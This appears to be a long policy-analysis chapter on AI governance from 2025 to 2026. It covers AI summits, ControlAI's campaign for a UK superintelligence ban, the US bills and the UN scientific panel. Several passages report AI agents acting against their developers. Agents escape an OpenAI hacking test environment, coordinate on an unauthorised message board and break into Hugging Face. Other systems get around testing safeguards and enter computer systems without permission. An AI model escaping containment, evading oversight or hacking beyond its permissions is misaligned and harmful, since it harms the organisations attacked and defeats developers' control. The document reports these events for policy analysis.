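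Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", which is close to the Cape Town researchers' judgement. Companies and investors pledged more than $200 billion.

### Studies of who took part

The most detailed work on participation comes from the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi. They held meetings on four continents before the New Delhi summit and a two-day event during it, with a closed forum for researchers and civil society on 16 February and an open conference the next day. *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar 2026) reports a total of about 500 participants, 120 speakers and 21 sessions. The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*, which contains the partners' own recommendations,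 puts attendance at more than 400, including nearly 50 academic and civil society leaders from poorer regions whom the project helped to attend.

Hickok and colleagues' main finding is a "participation paradox", in which hosts invite civil society groups to speak on panels but leave them out of setting the agenda and making decisions. They say this held at every summit, including Paris, where the working groups had "variable impact". They trace it to the way the summits run. No secretariat or rulebook carries over from one host to the next, so groups learn late how they can contribute. Nobody checks whether governments did what they promised at the previous summit. Hosts also have no standard way to collect outside comments and feed them into a draft.

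This testimony is informed but limited as evidence. The project did not survey a sample of participants or compare drafts, and because it exists to promote wider participation, its organisers were likely to find too little of it. But the EU documents, which the organisers did not use, support their main point. Their own conference took place a week after negotiators had finished with the text.

They recommend that hosts publish the comments they receive and explain how those comments affected the outcome. This would help campaigners, and it would give researchers the dated records they need for process tracing, which are mostly missing for Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that includes companies and civil society groups, goes further in *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit*, calling for civil society to have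 a seat where governments negotiate and draft the official outcomes. Governments may resist that, as the Council of Europe did when it closed its drafting group to observers.

### The case for the broader summits

Many governments had good reasons to welcome the change. At Bletchley, a few rich countries and China had set the terms of the discussion, and most of the world was absent. A country where few people can afford to use AI has more immediate concerns than whether a model built in California might escape human control. The Paris and New Delhi texts, which dozens of such countries signed, covered the cost of computing, access to data and training for workers. Research ICT Africa argues that talks about frontier risks have ignored harms already common in Africa, such as AI-assisted hate campaigns and interference in elections. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention those harms either.

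Some experts in rich countries also preferred the new agenda. In *Expert Comment*, Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green criticised Paris as a missed opportunity for global governance but welcomed the move away from the AI safety framing.

At the Paris summit, Macron also launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, with $400 million and the support of several governments, charities and companies. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that the summits that matter result in "institutions, money, change and delivery". By that measure, Paris ranks with Bletchley, which produced the British institute, but Current AI's money went to open data and tools rather than to testing dangerous models.

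A large group of signatories could also be valuable later, because if governments ever negotiate a treaty on AI, those that have taken part in four summits will at least have officials who know the subject. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* observes that the American endorsement in New Delhi was noteworthy because the Trump administration had refused the Paris text and withdrawn from several international organisations.

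The United States still opposed global rules when it endorsed the declaration. On 20 February, Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). It could still endorse the declaration because nothing in the text conflicted with that position.

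### Did wider participation weaken the safety content?

The number of signatories grew from 29 to 60 to 91, while the safety content shrank almost to nothing. The French policy analyst Jessica Galissaire gave Euronews (2025) the usual explanation, that when so many countries draft a text together, the search for a common denominator often ends in "a very weak statement, or even platitudes".

The number of governments is the remaining explanation for the weaker commitments, since the crowds arrived after the drafting and most of the civil society groups wanted a stronger text. Having more governments doesn't automatically weaken a text, though. The United States and China are probably the hardest pair to bring together, yet at Bletchley both had accepted the phrase about catastrophic harm. A reluctant government can decline to sign, as two did in Paris, but it can't stop the others from going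 ahead. The host therefore has to choose between a stronger text and a longer list of signatories.

The hosts' own priorities explain more, at least in Paris. France's governance group had been meeting for seven months by February 2025, so the broader programme was under way by about July 2024, four months before Donald Trump won the election. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, notes that the summit's name already showed the turn from safety to adoption. The French government had also tried in 2023 to keep binding duties for foundation models out of the EU's AI Act. It had little reason to build a summit around the dangers of these models while it was attracting investment for them.

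The new American government had little influence on the Paris text. It took office only three weeks before the summit, and the phrase it reportedly objected to stayed in. It did affect who signed and the mood of the summit. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, described Vance's speech as an effort to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", but the Paris hosts had already moved it some way in that direction.

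India had its own agenda for the New Delhi summit. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) notes that the outcome closely mirrors the "AI for All" approach India had planned beforehand. But that approach does not explain why a text about sharing AI's benefits leaves out "inclusive", "sustainable" and "human rights". All three terms fitted India's theme, and India had signed up to them in Paris as co-chair. The United States had reportedly objected to "inclusive" and "sustainable". While officials were still gathering endorsements, the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that "we are just trying to maximize the number", according to Common Dreams. A host trying to maximize endorsements has a strong reason to remove wording that a reluctant government might refuse to sign.

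Seeking wide participation probably did weaken the New Delhi text, but because India wanted many governments, including the United States, to endorse it, not because 89 governments bargained over every line. The missing words could also have another explanation, such as India's own preference or an objection from China or Russia. An early Indian draft would help to show which is right. If it included "human rights", India took the words out because another government asked it to or because it expected one to ask. If the draft never had them, the text was already weak before other governments saw it.

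## Campaigns in national parliaments, 2024 to 2026

An advocacy group can ask members of parliament for meetings even if summit hosts don't invite it. ControlAI, a London group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has been requesting such meetings since late 2024. By September 2026, more than 125 British legislators publicly supported the group, and one of them had introduced a bill it wrote. The government refused to back the bill but promised to seek a global agreement on AI in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. ControlAI's supporters had also asked for a global agreement, but they wanted it to ban superintelligence.

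### How ControlAI recruits legislators

The campaign has six steps:

1. Staff write to legislators they have never met and ask for a meeting.
2. At the meeting they explain what superintelligence is and why some leading researchers think it could cause human extinction.
3. They ask the legislator to sign a public statement.
4. Members of the public write to their own representatives through the group's website.
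5. Supporters raise the subject in parliament, sometimes with ControlAI's help.
6. The group drafts a bill and finds a supporter to introduce it.

Signing takes little of a legislator's time, and it gives ControlAI a name to show the next legislator. The group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, displays well-known supporters such as Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, and Sir John Whittingdale, a former Conservative cabinet minister. ControlAI credits the list partly to the "thousands of messages" that supporters have received from the public. Speaking in a debate or introducing a bill takes more work, and far fewer legislators have done either.

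By its own count, ControlAI has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany since November 2024, as well as the British prime minister's office. It also reports more than 125 supporters in Britain and more than 30 in Canada. These figures don't give a success rate, because the briefings cover four countries and the supporter counts only two, and some supporters may have signed without a briefing.

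ControlAI's list of signatories grew fastest in its first year. TIME reported 16 in February 2025, and there were over 100 by December. About 25 more had joined by September 2026, although AI was in the news much more by then. ControlAI may have signed up the most receptive legislators first.

### What outsiders can confirm

The supporters' names are public, so anyone can check the list by asking them. Parliament's record confirms some of the later steps. Opening a debate in the House of Lords on 29 January 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt said, "I record my thanks to ControlAI for the support it is giving me." The transcript is on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes the official record. Three weeks earlier Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, had also thanked the group for help with a speech. According to the transcript on the same site, he made ControlAI's own requests of the government,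 asking it to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban.

It is equally clear that ControlAI drafted the bill. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported this the day before the bill was introduced, and the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* later confirmed it. This evidence is stronger than any for an advocacy group's role at Bletchley.

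ControlAI is the only source for the number of briefings and the contact with the prime minister's office. Its list of supporters also overlaps with those of other campaigns. For example, Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, endorses ControlAI and also signed PauseAI's letter about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding up different groups' signatures would therefore count some people twice.

### From a public statement to a bill

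On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Early signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people later signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the extinction statement of 2023, did not sign this one.

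On 8 December, the Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians on ControlAI's list, including some from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, wanted binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. Two days later, MPs discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where they cannot pass or amend laws. One speaker discussed AI-designed medicines and then a large cyberattack that AI had carried out with very little human help (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

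The Lords debate in January was the first real test of the argument for an international moratorium. Lord Hunt pointed out that states had agreed arms treaties in the 1980s and 1990s, and that Britain had made rules on embryo research before the science required them. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium with binding international rules the only hope. Another speaker cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and claimed that every country had signed it within two years, but not every UN member had ratified it until 2009.

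Several peers who took the danger seriously still doubted the proposed moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought it unenforceable after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute. He wanted the government to consider giving the institute a legal right to test models. Lord Markham, another Conservative, feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first, since it would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme. That comparison looks weak for current methods, which depend on enormous data centres, but it would be stronger if training became much cheaper.

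The minister, Baroness Lloyd, made no commitment, saying that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use and that she could not speculate about legislation. Peers asked again on 3 February, and the government answered that it would "legislate where necessary", according to Parallel Parliament. Peers called for a general AI bill in a debate on 4 June, also recorded by Parallel Parliament. By 16 July ministers were promising a "regulation for growth" bill instead, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows.

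Andy Burnham became prime minister that month and gave the AI minister a seat in cabinet. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without government office make a short speech in favour of a new law.

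Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they asked him to support the bill and to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement through "a coalition of the willing". The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The letter had only a little over half as many signatories as ControlAI's list of supporters. Some people on the list may not have been asked to sign, and time was short. But Sobel describes the list as supporting binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which a legislator could want without wanting a ban.

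### What the bill would forbid

An MP can introduce a Ten Minute Rule bill with only a title and a summary. The full text in circulation is ControlAI's own draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. It defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the state, not by comparison with human intelligence. A system qualifies if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, evade, subvert or otherwise defeat the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police.

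This wording avoids the argument about how to measure intelligence, but if a system could defeat the armed forces, it would be too late to prosecute its developer. The wording is also broad enough that a prosecutor might apply it to existing AI agents that can break into government networks, though few people would call those agents superintelligent.

The draft deals with the first difficulty by controlling three "precursors". The first is computing power. The government could require large suppliers of AI computing to record who their customers are, how much they use and, where known, for what purpose. The second is a set of dangerous skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons, all without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against a significant improvement in any of these, for example by filtering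 training data. The third, which the draft bans outright, is automated AI research, meaning AI that does a substantial part of the work of building better AI and chooses its own methods.

These controls would affect companies now, long before anyone built a superintelligence. A firm that deliberately trained a model to break into systems on its own would commit an offence, even if it planned to sell the model to banks for testing their defences. The draft expressly rules out an intention to produce benefits as an excuse. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Inspectors could enter premises and test systems in secret, and ministers could order a developer to stop an activity for six months at a time.

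The bill would also require the British government to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, with inspections and enforcement. The government would have to hold at least one ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. The Home Secretary, who deals with policing and terrorism, would have to publish negotiating aims and report to Parliament each year on progress towards them.

The draft is detailed but unfinished. For instance, its penalty for failing to take precautions cites a subsection about reviewing documents, but the offence is two subsections later. Government drafters would have to correct such errors, and a committee would have to decide how much ordinary security work the ban on precursor skills should cover.

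### Why the government refused

The government first said that the bill's approach was wrong, but that the government was exploring future interventions, according to *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, BriefTea's summary of the Guardian's report. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued at the Labour Party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

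The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating English law, since a developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. Copying without permission is unlikely to be a crime and usually leads to a civil lawsuit by the owner. A company with enough money could therefore lawfully develop a frontier model in Britain.

Narayan's argument about computing power is stronger, because the largest training runs do take place abroad. But ControlAI's draft applies when a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens in Britain, wherever the computers are. It might well cover Google DeepMind's researchers in London even if their model trained in an American data centre.

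Narayan made a better case in a speech at Imperial College on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said that early laws on child labour in factories had achieved little until 1833, when the government created inspectors to enforce them. He concluded that Britain needed expert institutions as well as laws, and praised the AI Security Institute. But the factory inspectors had a statutory right to enter the mills, while the institute has no statutory right to examine a model. The example therefore supports Lord Tarassenko's proposal at least as well as the minister's.

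Narayan also said the government would "legislate wherever necessary", which is almost exactly what the Lords had heard in February. The bill, the letter and a report from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, all came between those two statements. The committee wanted a general AI law and an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights*. Ministers sounded more worried about AI in October than in February, but their commitment to legislate was no firmer.

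### What happened on 13 November

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate and vote on its principle, on Friday 13 November 2026, but MPs almost certainly neither debated it nor voted on it. Six days later, the Welsh MP Ben Lake led a debate on the risks of advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first debate on regulating advanced AI systems in the House of Commons chamber, which it could not have been if MPs had debated Sobel's bill the week before.

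A private member's bill can be given a date for debate and still not be debated. MPs consider these bills on a limited number of Fridays, and those whose sponsors won a ballot go first. Parallel Parliament notes that the rest are unlikely to progress unless they are high on the day's list or nobody opposes them. When time runs out, the clerk reads the remaining titles, and a single MP can stop each bill by calling "Object". Westminster Brief records that MPs stopped a series of bills this way on one Friday in 2025, including one on the safety of multi-storey car parks, and that each bill got a new date. Dates can also change beforehand, and UK Parliament (2026) warns that they may be provisional.

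The government opposed Sobel's bill, so it had little chance of passing unopposed. It has not had its second reading and will lapse at the end of the parliamentary session unless the government unexpectedly finds time for it. *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, predicted this but also called the bill arguably the most significant legislative move on AI safety in Britain so far. Lake's debate could not change the law either, though he planned to use it to call for binding rules and for British leadership through the G20.

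### From a "global code" to a Manchester compact

The government was much more receptive to the letter's second request. By 22 September, 11 days after the letter, Burnham was saying that Britain would use its G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). At the party conference he promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20, and then to develop a "new global code" covering AI's benefits and risks.

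Burnham gave more detail on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said controlling AI would be the main goal of the presidency and that he wanted leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four principles: humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene; developers should be open about risks and report incidents; independent experts should assess how well developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

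| What the letter and the bill asked for | The government's position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government support for Sobel's bill | Refused |
| A ban on building superintelligence in Britain | None; the minister said that existing conditions already prevent it |
| Use of the G20 presidency for an international agreement | Adopted as the presidency's main goal |
| A worldwide ban on superintelligence | Absent from the four principles |

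The promise came soon after the request, which is consistent with influence by ControlAI, and the group says it had briefed the prime minister's office. But Burnham had brought AI policy into the cabinet before the letter, and the presidency was an obvious opportunity for any government that wanted to lead on the subject. The day after the letter, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower AI development and global cooperation. It would be hard to separate the effects of the letter and the essay, even with a dated draft of Burnham's September speech.

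Burnham's own explanation in November also cited a different source, a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It thought the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. Amodei had publicly asked for independent evaluation and openness about risks. Rishi Sunak had also met the heads of AI companies shortly before he announced the Bletchley summit in 2023.

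ControlAI probably made a small contribution to a decision that had several stronger causes. It helped ensure that legislators were asking for a G20 agreement when the prime minister was looking for something to do about AI, but it did not persuade him to ask for a ban.

A compact will be hard to reach. The G20 works by consensus, and its leaders' declarations are not legally binding. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) reports that by 4 December Politico was describing a plan for a "coalition of the willing" that faced American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements inside the British government and a tight timetable. The September letter had used the same phrase, but many governments have used it since the Iraq war, so the match is weak evidence of where the plan came from.

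### Canada and the US Congress

ControlAI has also used its method in Canada, where a campaign by lawmakers became public in June 2026 and the group now claims more than 30 supporters. That would be about 7 per cent of the Canadian parliament's 343 MPs and 105 senators, if all the supporters sit there. The British list equals at most 9 per cent of the roughly 1,450 MPs and peers, and less if members of the devolved legislatures are excluded. The Canadian campaign has therefore reached similar support in much less time, probably helped by the British example and the summer's news. A private member's bill would also be more likely to get a vote in Canada, because bills that reach the Canadian House of Commons' priority list normally get one.

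In the United States, the proposals came from inside Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. The bills would also pause work on today's most powerful models. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* sets out the terms, which the table compares with those of the British draft.

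| | ControlAI's British draft | Casar's House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the state's authorities | AI that surpasses humans in most fields, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Effect on current models | Precautions against dangerous skills; a ban on automated AI research | A halt to training, modification and new releases above 10²⁵ operations |
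| When the restrictions end | Never | The halt ends once a new department is staffed and has safety rules; the ban continues |
| Who enforces it | The Home Secretary | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |

The EU's AI Act requires testing and reporting for models that reach the same threshold, while Casar's bill would stop companies from training or even adjusting them. Both the British and American proposals also seek international agreement, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes.

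The November elections improved the prospects of the American bills only a little. Democrats won both chambers, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who introduced the House bill with Casar, wants a pause, regulation and a ban at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". But the bills are still in committee and will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the Senate they would normally need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Trump could then veto them, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. His administration has ruled out even compulsory licences for new models, so a ban is very unlikely to become law before he leaves office in January 2029.

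The elections also gave Democrats no clear mandate for a ban. Landes reports that about 33 of 45 local ballot measures restricting data centres passed, but voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. Sanders and Casar benefit more immediately from control of committees, because a Democratic chair can hold hearings and summon company executives to testify under oath without the president's consent.

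### What is a signature worth?

A backbench MP or a peer gives up almost nothing by signing ControlAI's statement, because the signature does not commit them to a vote and the government bears the consequences of whatever follows. A legislator can even sign because the government is certain to refuse. Some of the support for an autonomous weapons treaty in Geneva may have carried equally little risk. Serving ministers, whose support would matter most, cannot normally sign a letter against government policy, which is one reason so many of the senior signatories are former ministers.

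Sceptics can also point to Bloomington, Indiana, where the city council voted 7–0 in November 2026 to ban superintelligence. Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, admitted that the city could not enforce it but hoped other cities would act. Mayor Kerry Thomson announced that she would veto it, saying that "passing a law carries responsibilities beyond stating a principle" (Indiana Public Media, *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*, 2026). To enforce the ban, she would have had to find violations and perhaps monitor private computers.

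Advocates reply that signatures change which questions ministers have to answer. Sobel argued that his bill would compel the government to "reckon with the threats on our doorstep". *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026), an opinion article in The Jakarta Post, similarly argued that the letter to Burnham mattered more as a sign that AI was becoming a security issue than for the ban. Governments accept economic costs for security that they would not accept for technology policy.

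There is some evidence for this. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that she could not speculate about new laws. By the autumn the AI minister was trying to explain why superintelligence was already impossible to build in Britain. He would have had little need to make that argument without a bill to ban superintelligence. His explanation was poor, but lawyers could examine it in public. The prime minister's later warnings are harder to attribute to the signatories. He told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the subject had grown in importance since July. During that period AI agents hacked companies, while the number of names on ControlAI's list barely changed.

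Collecting signatures seems most useful for finding the few legislators who will do more than sign. Lord Hunt secured a debate that put a minister on the record, and Sobel put ControlAI's draft on Parliament's agenda. Both did more for the group than dozens of other signatories. The number of supporters is therefore a poor measure of the campaign's success, though it is the figure the group advertises.

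The government's regulation for growth bill could be a harder test of ControlAI's support in parliament. MPs and peers can propose amendments to a government bill, and ministers have to defeat them or give way. If ControlAI's supporters tried to add compulsory testing of frontier models, each of them would have to vote, and the Labour MPs among them would have to vote against their own government.

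## The United Nations and the call for an international AI institution, 2025 to 2026

Andy Burnham's AI compact will need the agreement of every G20 member, whereas the 193 states in the UN General Assembly can settle most questions by majority vote. The Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to look into a third body, an international institution for frontier AI. The leaders seem to have acted mainly because AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer and the heads of AI companies were now saying publicly that development was too fast, although campaigners had wanted firm international limits for years.

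### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments had agreed in principle to both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. An advisory group appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended them the same year. The group also considered an international AI agency but decided it was too early for one.

The General Assembly settled the details of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They review existing research on AI's benefits, risks and effects, and publish a main report each year as well as shorter briefs. The main report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can write that a type of safeguard keeps failing but can't tell governments to ban the models that rely on it. The panel has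 no right to examine a model or obtain a company's documents, and its remit excludes military AI.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. Guterres nominated 40 of them, with no more than two from any country or institution, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States said the UN was exceeding its mandate. The members include Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. Both had publicly backed international limits on AI a few months earlier. Their appointment put supporters of strict rules inside the UN's scientific process, although the panel's terms prevent them from recommending those rules in its reports.

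NGOs have no seats on the panel, but they can offer it evidence. When the first brief came out in September 2026, Guterres encouraged outside experts to engage with the panel and mentioned AI companies and safety institutes in particular, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is more open. Governments meet once a year with companies, researchers and civil society groups, who can speak in its thematic discussions. Each meeting ends with a summary by two co-chairs, so there is no negotiated text to influence or sign. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside a yearly AI conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency.

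In January 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, proposed a roadmap for the Dialogue. Governments would negotiate a single framework instrument with annexes, including a common way to evaluate frontier models. The Dialogue had no mandate to negotiate one, so the proposal would have needed a new decision by the General Assembly.

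The policies of the two largest AI powers were already diverging. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the Trump administration issued orders favouring voluntary rules and faster adoption, while China continued to build support for a World AI Cooperation Organization of its own.

### The red lines call and its deadline

Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. The Future Society, the French Center for AI Safety and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley had prepared it. More than 200 prominent people supported it, including ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025).

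The signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. These red lines are uses or behaviours that no government or company may allow under any circumstances. The organisers gave examples, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or building systems that can copy themselves without human approval, but the call itself did not specify which lines to adopt. As with the extinction statement of 2023, this made it easier for people with different priorities to sign, but it left governments with the difficult task of agreeing on a list.

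Fifteen months was very little time. The cluster munitions treaty took about that long, but only after governments had agreed on the subject and chosen a forum. They had done neither for AI in general. By late October 2026, two commentators who supported red lines were looking to a June 2027 summit to establish them, which suggests that they no longer expected governments to meet the deadline.

### From Hugging Face to the General Assembly

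In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's later investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic and Google also reported security incidents involving their models, according to Diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius*.

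Diplomats could no longer treat loss of control as a purely theoretical problem. The agents had done something that their developer did not want and did not notice in time, although they had not threatened humanity. The table shows how the subject reached the UN.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for slower development; Sam Altman and Elon Musk express agreement |
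| 16 September | Norway's prime minister says he is contacting other governments; Guterres lists "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats |
| 21 September | The scientific panel publishes its first brief; 22 leaders publish *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* |
| 22 September | The General Assembly's general debate opens |
| 23 September | Company heads brief the Security Council |
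| 25 September | The United States announces an AI incident channel with China |

The panel's first brief, on AI agents and the risk of losing control of them, covered the Hugging Face attack. Aguirre (2026) notes in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a Future of Life Institute statement, that the panel warned existing safeguards were "unravelling". The panel produced the brief quickly, having existed for only seven months, but it came out on the same day as the leaders' call. Norway's prime minister had already been working on a response for at least five days, so the brief probably gave the leaders some scientific support without prompting them to act.

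In the general debate, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua, describes several speeches that took very different positions. Guterres wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused technology companies of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. South Korea's Lee Jae Myung was more worried that poorer countries would miss the benefits. Emmanuel Macron wanted governments to be able to audit AI models themselves, but said France meant to take part in the race to build them.

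### What the leaders asked for

Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb launched the call in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text, which is fewer than 300 words long.

It opens with AI's potential for science and the economy, then turns to "serious risks to safety and security". The leaders mention systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. They also cite warnings from scientists and executives that AI development could outpace people's ability to manage it. They say that AI must remain "under human direction, oversight and control", and that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. They then make three requests.

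| Addressed to | What the leaders want | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access | Who makes the testing mandatory, and what happens if a model fails |
| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and scientific capacity for every region | Which standards, and by when |
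| UN member states | To "explore" creating an international institution | Its powers, budget, membership and legal form |

In their first request, the signatories ask companies to develop protocols that include mandatory testing, but they don't ask parliaments to require the tests. A company could make testing mandatory under its own rules, as several had promised to do at Seoul, and then change those rules. The signatories probably intended something stronger than what they wrote.

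The proposed institution would set standards and "enable verification", meaning it would help states check whether others were keeping to an agreement. It would also bring governments together when AI reached certain levels of capability. The leaders do not specify these levels, but an example might be a model that could do most of the research needed to build its successor. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders did not create a UN agency or a compulsory testing system.

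Other reports made the plan sound more advanced. According to *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, on the Swiss news site cash.ch, the institution would set binding standards, but the original text never uses the word "binding". A fact box in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (2026), published by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, says the institution would summon states that cross the limits. In the original, it would convene states once someone's AI had crossed a threshold, which implies a meeting rather than a punishment.

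In the call, the signatories express concern and make a request, but they do not commit to any specific action. Even the weak autonomous weapons decision of November went further, because it assigned a group of experts to draft a text and set a date for the group's report.

### Who signed it

The call had 22 signatories at launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission, including two from Finland. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) confirms the number of countries, which the Future of Life Institute mistakenly counted as 22.

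The European countries were Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The others were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Most signatories were presidents or prime ministers, but foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Turkey and the Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

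The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign. They include the countries where the leading frontier companies have their headquarters and all four hosts of the AI summits up to New Delhi. France's absence is odd, since its government used its presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting on frontier AI two days later. Macron's remark about taking part in the race may help explain it, because a country trying to build its own frontier company has more to lose from international limits, though he did not give this reason himself.

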